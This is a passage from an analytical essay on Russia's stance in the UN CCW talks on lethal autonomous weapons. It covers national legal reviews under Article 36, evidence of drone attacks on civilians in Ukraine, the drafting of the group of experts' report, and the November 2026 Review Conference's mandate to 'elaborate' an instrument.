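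Russia has since opposed other forms of outside involvement. In June 2026 it warned against "arbitrary international oversight" of military AI. It also rejected a suggestion that international bodies help states make private companies comply with the law, saying each state should regulate this itself. But Russia told the CCW parties in 2024 that its national reports under the convention regularly cover its demining work, so it accepts at least some regular reporting on the aftermath of weapons.

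### The evidence from Ukraine

Mako argues that the war in Ukraine contradicts Russia's case for relying on technology and national control. He writes that Russian short-range drones, Lancet loitering munitions and long-range Shahed drones have frequently struck homes, civilian vehicles, hospitals and schools. He cites UN reports and Human Rights Watch investigations that describe widespread and systematic conduct, including deliberate attacks that spread terror and drive people from their homes. He notes that this conduct may amount to crimes against humanity.

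Mako's figures for civilians killed or injured by short-range drones in 2025 add up to 3,865, a rise of 120 per cent on the year before, which implies roughly 1,750 in 2024. Both armies use these drones, and he doesn't separate Russian drones from Ukrainian ones, or drones with AI functions from those that a pilot flies throughout. The figures therefore show how dangerous short-range drones have become for civilians, but not how often automated targeting made a mistake.

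Mako's most telling example is a drone that its operator controls through a fibre-optic cable. Electronic jamming can't cut the link, so the operator keeps a live view and can abort the attack at any time. Russia lists such "timely intervention and deactivation" among its methods of human control. Yet Mako reports that Russian forces have used these drones to hunt civilians, in what people have called a "human safari".

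A legal reviewer could reasonably have approved that drone. The operator can direct it at a single military vehicle, its effects are fairly small, and it follows the operator's commands. Article 36 doesn't require a reviewer to foresee every misuse, so the drone may have passed a sound review even though deliberately killing a civilian with it is unlawful. Mako considers Ukraine's use of AI tools more restrained than Russia's, which suggests that orders and discipline explain much of the harm.

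Evidence that a review had failed might show, for example, that a drone's recognition software repeatedly mistook ambulances for military trucks, that the error had already appeared in tests, and that the ministry fielded the drone without limits on its use. To establish this, investigators would need the drone's logs and test records, and a way to tell whether the operator or the software chose the target. Casualty totals don't contain this information.

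Russia denies in general terms that its forces act unlawfully. In its November 2024 paper, it said that it "stands fully committed" to IHL and accused Ukraine of numerous violations, including 167 cases in Donetsk in which civilians set off small scatterable mines. The paper doesn't address the incidents Mako relies on. It is mainly about mines and doesn't mention drones, and Russia submitted it before any of the 2025 casualties.

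The attacks count more heavily against Russia's wider claim that faithful national compliance is enough. In Russia's scheme, the same government approves the weapon, trains the operator, gives the order and investigates complaints. If the findings Mako cites are correct, these safeguards have failed to stop repeated attacks that existing law already forbids. Russia's defenders could reply that a new treaty on autonomous weapons wouldn't have stopped the attacks either, since an army willing to break existing law could also break a new treaty. This is a good argument against expecting much from another prohibition alone. It is less persuasive against outside checks, because assurances from a government that deliberately breaks the rules are the least reliable.

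## How Russia has defended the position in negotiations

The CCW works by consensus, so Russia can keep weapons reviews national without persuading other governments that national reviews are enough. It has raised objections about the wording on reviews, the mandate to negotiate, and procedure, such as agendas and who may attend. On the public record, it has fought much harder over the mandate and procedure than over reviews, probably because the draft clause on reviews was already close to what it wanted.

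### Mandates and votes

In 2021 many states wanted the CCW's Sixth Review Conference to open treaty negotiations, while Russia insisted on a "discussion mandate". The conference told the GGE to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", which did not commit states to a treaty. The following March, less than two weeks after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused to adopt the agenda for the GGE's session, so delegations had to talk informally.

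In 2023 the CCW parties gave the GGE its last mandate, which was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", and report to the Review Conference in 2026. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, called this "a carefully crafted formula" in a speech published by Netherlands and You as *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. Supporters of a treaty could use the mandate to draft something that looked like one, while Russia could maintain that the result was only a list of ideas.

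Russia has no veto in the UN General Assembly, and it has voted against the Assembly's resolutions on lethal autonomous weapons. The first passed in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, and the second a year later by 166 to 3. In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved a third by 156 votes to 5. The United States, which had supported the first two, voted against the third.

Russia's stated reason is that the GGE is the right forum and that parallel talks would undermine it. At the GGE's last session, Russia again defended the group as the right forum, calling it "the best possible way" to discuss the subject, according to the machine-made transcript in United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The United Kingdom also told that meeting that the CCW was the right forum, because it brings legal, military and technical experts together. The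 argument is reasonable, but Russia can also block a treaty on its own in the CCW.

### The clause on legal reviews

From 2024 the chair collected the group's work in a "rolling text", an evolving draft of elements for a possible instrument. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, provides that states "should" conduct legal reviews when they study, develop, acquire or adopt LAWS. The clause encourages them to exchange practices voluntarily, "bearing in mind national security considerations or commercial restrictions on proprietary information". It doesn't prescribe a method or require states to publish anything.

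The December 2025 clause is very close to Russia's 2024 submission, which accepted voluntary exchange with the same two reservations. The resemblance is poor evidence that Russia shaped the clause, because the GGE's 2019 consensus report already contained almost the same caveat about security and commercial secrets. The 2019 report also stated that countries were free to decide how to conduct their reviews, which the clause leaves out.

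The December text goes further than Russia's papers by saying that states should also review any modification that has "a significant impact" on how a system identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. The retrained loitering munition described earlier, which began to mistake four times as many civilian vehicles for tanks, would almost certainly meet that test if it counted as a LAWS. However, the ministry that ordered the retraining would still decide whether the impact was significant.

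Supporters of a treaty thought the clause was too weak. In March 2026, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) reminded delegates that Article 36 already makes reviews a legal obligation. It asked them to delete the introductory words "in addition to their legal obligations" so that the section could become the basis for binding rules.

By August the clause had become paragraph 39. According to the United Nations transcript for 31 August, the Turkish delegate said the paragraph now took language directly from Article 36, which Türkiye could not accept because it has not joined Additional Protocol I. However, the December text had already listed the article's four stages. Türkiye complained more specifically that several paragraphs, including 39, had moved from "should" towards "must".

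Ukraine answered this two days later, according to the United Nations transcript for 2 September. Its delegate pointed out that some states outside the protocol have effective review procedures while some parties have none, so a commitment to review weapons need not depend on the treaty. He called reviews an "emerging standard" that the paragraph could help to develop. This is a good answer to the claim that only parties can be expected to review weapons, but it would do little to reassure Türkiye, which was worried about acquiring new obligations in this way.

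The United Kingdom's position was closer to Russia's. It wanted the first sentence to follow existing law more strictly, and thought the paragraph was valuable mainly for the voluntary exchange of practice, which could build international confidence in the standards states apply. Peru wanted firmer wording and asked the chair to delete "as appropriate" from the introduction, in case a state read the phrase as permission to skip a review it was already legally required to conduct.

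Russia spoke at length on 31 August, shortly after Canada, and did not mention reviews. It called the chair's draft "a very good foundation" and said that the remaining differences needed only "one more small step". Its silence on reviews is understandable, because as a party to the protocol it already has the duty that Türkiye was trying to avoid, and the draft did not include the universal mechanism that Russia had rejected in 2021. But much of the bargaining took place in informal consultations, where Russia may have said more about the clause.

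Russia did want to change the definition. It asked to add "causing death to a person" to the description of how a LAWS engages a target, because the group's mandate concerns *lethal* systems. The United States, India and Israel wanted the words "with lethal force", and China wanted to specify that LAWS are designed to kill. Norway replied that under Russia's wording, states could find out whether a weapon was a LAWS only after firing it. That would be a serious defect in a rule about reviews, which have to take place before anyone uses the weapon.

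Russia also objected to putting the elements in a subsection with its own title, which it said did not match the mandate. The layout matters because a separate, titled set of elements is easier to take out of a report and use as the first draft of a treaty.

### What the chair changed in September

On 3 September the chair circulated a revised report and explained his changes that morning, according to the United Nations transcript. He kept the separate subsection but amended what was apparently the review paragraph, now numbered 38, to meet "concerns over varying national obligations". He also adopted the word "material" throughout to describe the size of a change, as Britain had suggested for the review of modified weapons. Türkiye's and Britain's public requests are enough to explain both edits.

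The chair cut a paragraph that, in the December version, said states "shall" not make, buy, store or pass on LAWS that nobody could use lawfully, except small numbers for training and developing countermeasures. He explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken states' existing duties. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the cut that morning, and Chile, Cuba, New Zealand and the Philippines did so in the afternoon, according to the United Nations transcript.

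For early reviews, this deletion may matter more than the changes to the review paragraph itself. Suppose a reviewer concludes that nobody could ever use a prototype lawfully. The deleted paragraph would have ruled out building the weapon. Without that paragraph, the state may not use the weapon, but the text no longer rules out producing it. The deletion therefore leaves open whether a negative review has to stop a purchase, a point on which Lawand disagrees with Lapikhina's group.

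States also disagreed about design and development. Under the December text, states "must" take its prohibitions and measures into account in "the design, development, and use of LAWS". By September, Mexico and New Zealand wanted "should" in the corresponding paragraph, and Türkiye worried that a new phrase about "other possible measures" had no clear limits. The chair rewrote the paragraph to clarify what it covered and "what it does not cover".

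Weakening these references would remove a reason for engineers to treat the law as a design requirement, although Article 36 would still require parties such as Russia to review a weapon while they study and develop it. A team that learns at the design stage that its software needs better data on civilian vehicles can collect the data. If lawyers raise the problem just before delivery, the ministry will be under pressure from a contract, a schedule and perhaps a war to approve the weapon with a few limits on its use.

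The chair later told the committee preparing the Review Conference that the group had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September (United Nations, 2026). In a statement on the report, Türkiye insisted that the group's work should not serve as a step towards a binding instrument. According to the United Nations transcript, it also said that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data, both of which an outside reviewer would probably want to see.

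Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the report understated the group's progress but was still a sufficient foundation for negotiations. Løvold called it "heavily watered-down" and blamed the United States and Russia. In public, Russia had called the draft of 3 September "another step in the right direction", and the American delegate had thought it a sufficiently robust basis for moving forward but wanted to correct how it stated the law. The delegations discussed the paragraphs on human control informally that evening, so the public statements don't show who weakened which parts.

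### Observers and the blocked agenda

Russia has often raised procedural objections about campaigners and other observers. On 31 August it agreed to the GGE's rules of procedure, but said its agreement would become "null and void" if non-governmental participants "politicised" the work or accused states. The condition did not keep out the ICRC and Stop Killer Robots, which both spoke later that day, but it gave them a reason to avoid naming Russia.

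These disputes can take a lot of time. Russia repeated them on a larger scale at the Seventh Review Conference, which had five days to decide what should follow the GGE. Russia blocked the agenda at the opening session on 16 November in a dispute over observer rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

The blocked agenda does not by itself prove that Russia wanted the talks to fail, since a state could sincerely object to observers and still favour a treaty. But with a deadline on Friday, lost time hurts the side that needs a decision more than the side content without one. Keeping observers out also makes it harder to establish afterwards who objected to what.

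### The Review Conference, 16–21 November 2026

Before the conference began, Stop Killer Robots had counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text, including 66 of the CCW's 128 parties. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed negotiations, arguing that existing humanitarian law was sufficient, according to a Reuters report in The Moscow Times, *U.S. and Russia to Oppose Talks on Limiting Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

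The main proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to finish within a year, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). Løvold, who favours a treaty, followed the wording through the closed meetings:

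| When | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate | A legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A protocol, or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" to "specify" and "codify" existing law, with further rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | Negotiate | First a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
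| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus" | An instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" | An instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The 2:00 version no longer promised a treaty, but Russia reportedly still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation reportedly said the delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Some delegates suspected this was a tactic, since a diplomat who cannot agree to anything puts pressure on everyone else to give way. People outside the Russian government cannot easily tell whether the delegation really lacked instructions.

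Shortly before five in the morning, the conference decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". This wording is official, but the sequence of drafts and the reasons for each change come from reports of closed meetings. The 2021 mandate, five years earlier, also used the verb "elaborate", but referred to "possible measures" instead of "an instrument". The change is some progress, though the states have not settled whether the instrument will be binding, and any of them can still block a binding version.

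The American role is less clear. Løvold blames both countries in his headline and describes them "chipping away" at the text during the week. But he attributes the final refusal to accept the word "negotiate" to Russia alone, and the Guardian also attributes the collapse to Russian objections. The United States may have been willing to accept the 2:00 version, or it may have shared Russia's refusal and been content to let Russia take the blame. Its legal position also differs from Russia's, since a clause modelled on Article 36 could add to American obligations, as it could to Türkiye's.

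### Why Russia refuses to negotiate

Russia's stated reason, that existing law is enough, explains its opposition to new prohibitions but explains what happened on Friday less well. The "framework protocol" would mainly have specified and codified existing law, which sounds rather like the shared understanding of IHL that Russia had called for in June. Negotiations could have produced a protocol that repeated Article 36 and left all review methods to the states, and Russia could have vetoed anything more ambitious.

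Russia had reasons to refuse a negotiating mandate rather than wait to veto a treaty. Negotiations create drafts and deadlines, and each draft would have made Russia's eventual veto more conspicuous. States can also take a half-finished treaty to another forum, where one objection would not stop it. A government certain that it will never accept binding rules can avoid both problems by refusing the mandate.

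Critics disagree about how much to blame Russia and how much to blame the forum. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with risks from AI, blamed the consensus principle for "an empty agreement" that would drag out discussions for years. Løvold wrote that Russia and the United States got the process they wanted, in which either can veto binding rules. Military interest is the simplest motive to suggest, since Russia is fielding drones with automatic target acquisition during a war and has little reason to invite new limits on them.

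Anna Nadibaidze offers a different explanation in *Great power identity in Russia's position on autonomous weapons systems* (2022), based on Russian statements in the CCW from 2014 to 2022. She argues that Russia's position follows from how it sees itself. It wants a multipolar world in which no Western group sets the rules, and wants other states to recognise it as an equal in global affairs. In her view, Russia values the CCW because it takes part as an equal and decisions there require its agreement.

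Her account makes sense of behavior that military interest explains poorly, such as Russia's complaint about who gets to define "responsible" AI and its readiness to fight over criticism from observers, which doesn't restrict any weapons. It also helps explain why Russia keeps attending the talks and contributing papers when it could ignore them. But the United States and Israel also opposed negotiations without sharing Russia's grievance about a Western-led order, so identity can't be the whole explanation for resisting a treaty.

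If Russia mainly wants status, other states might win its agreement by giving it a large part in drafting, but if it mainly wants freedom to field weapons, it would accept only an instrument with no real limits. On the last night, the majority kept weakening the text until Russia stopped objecting, which tested the second possibility more than the first.
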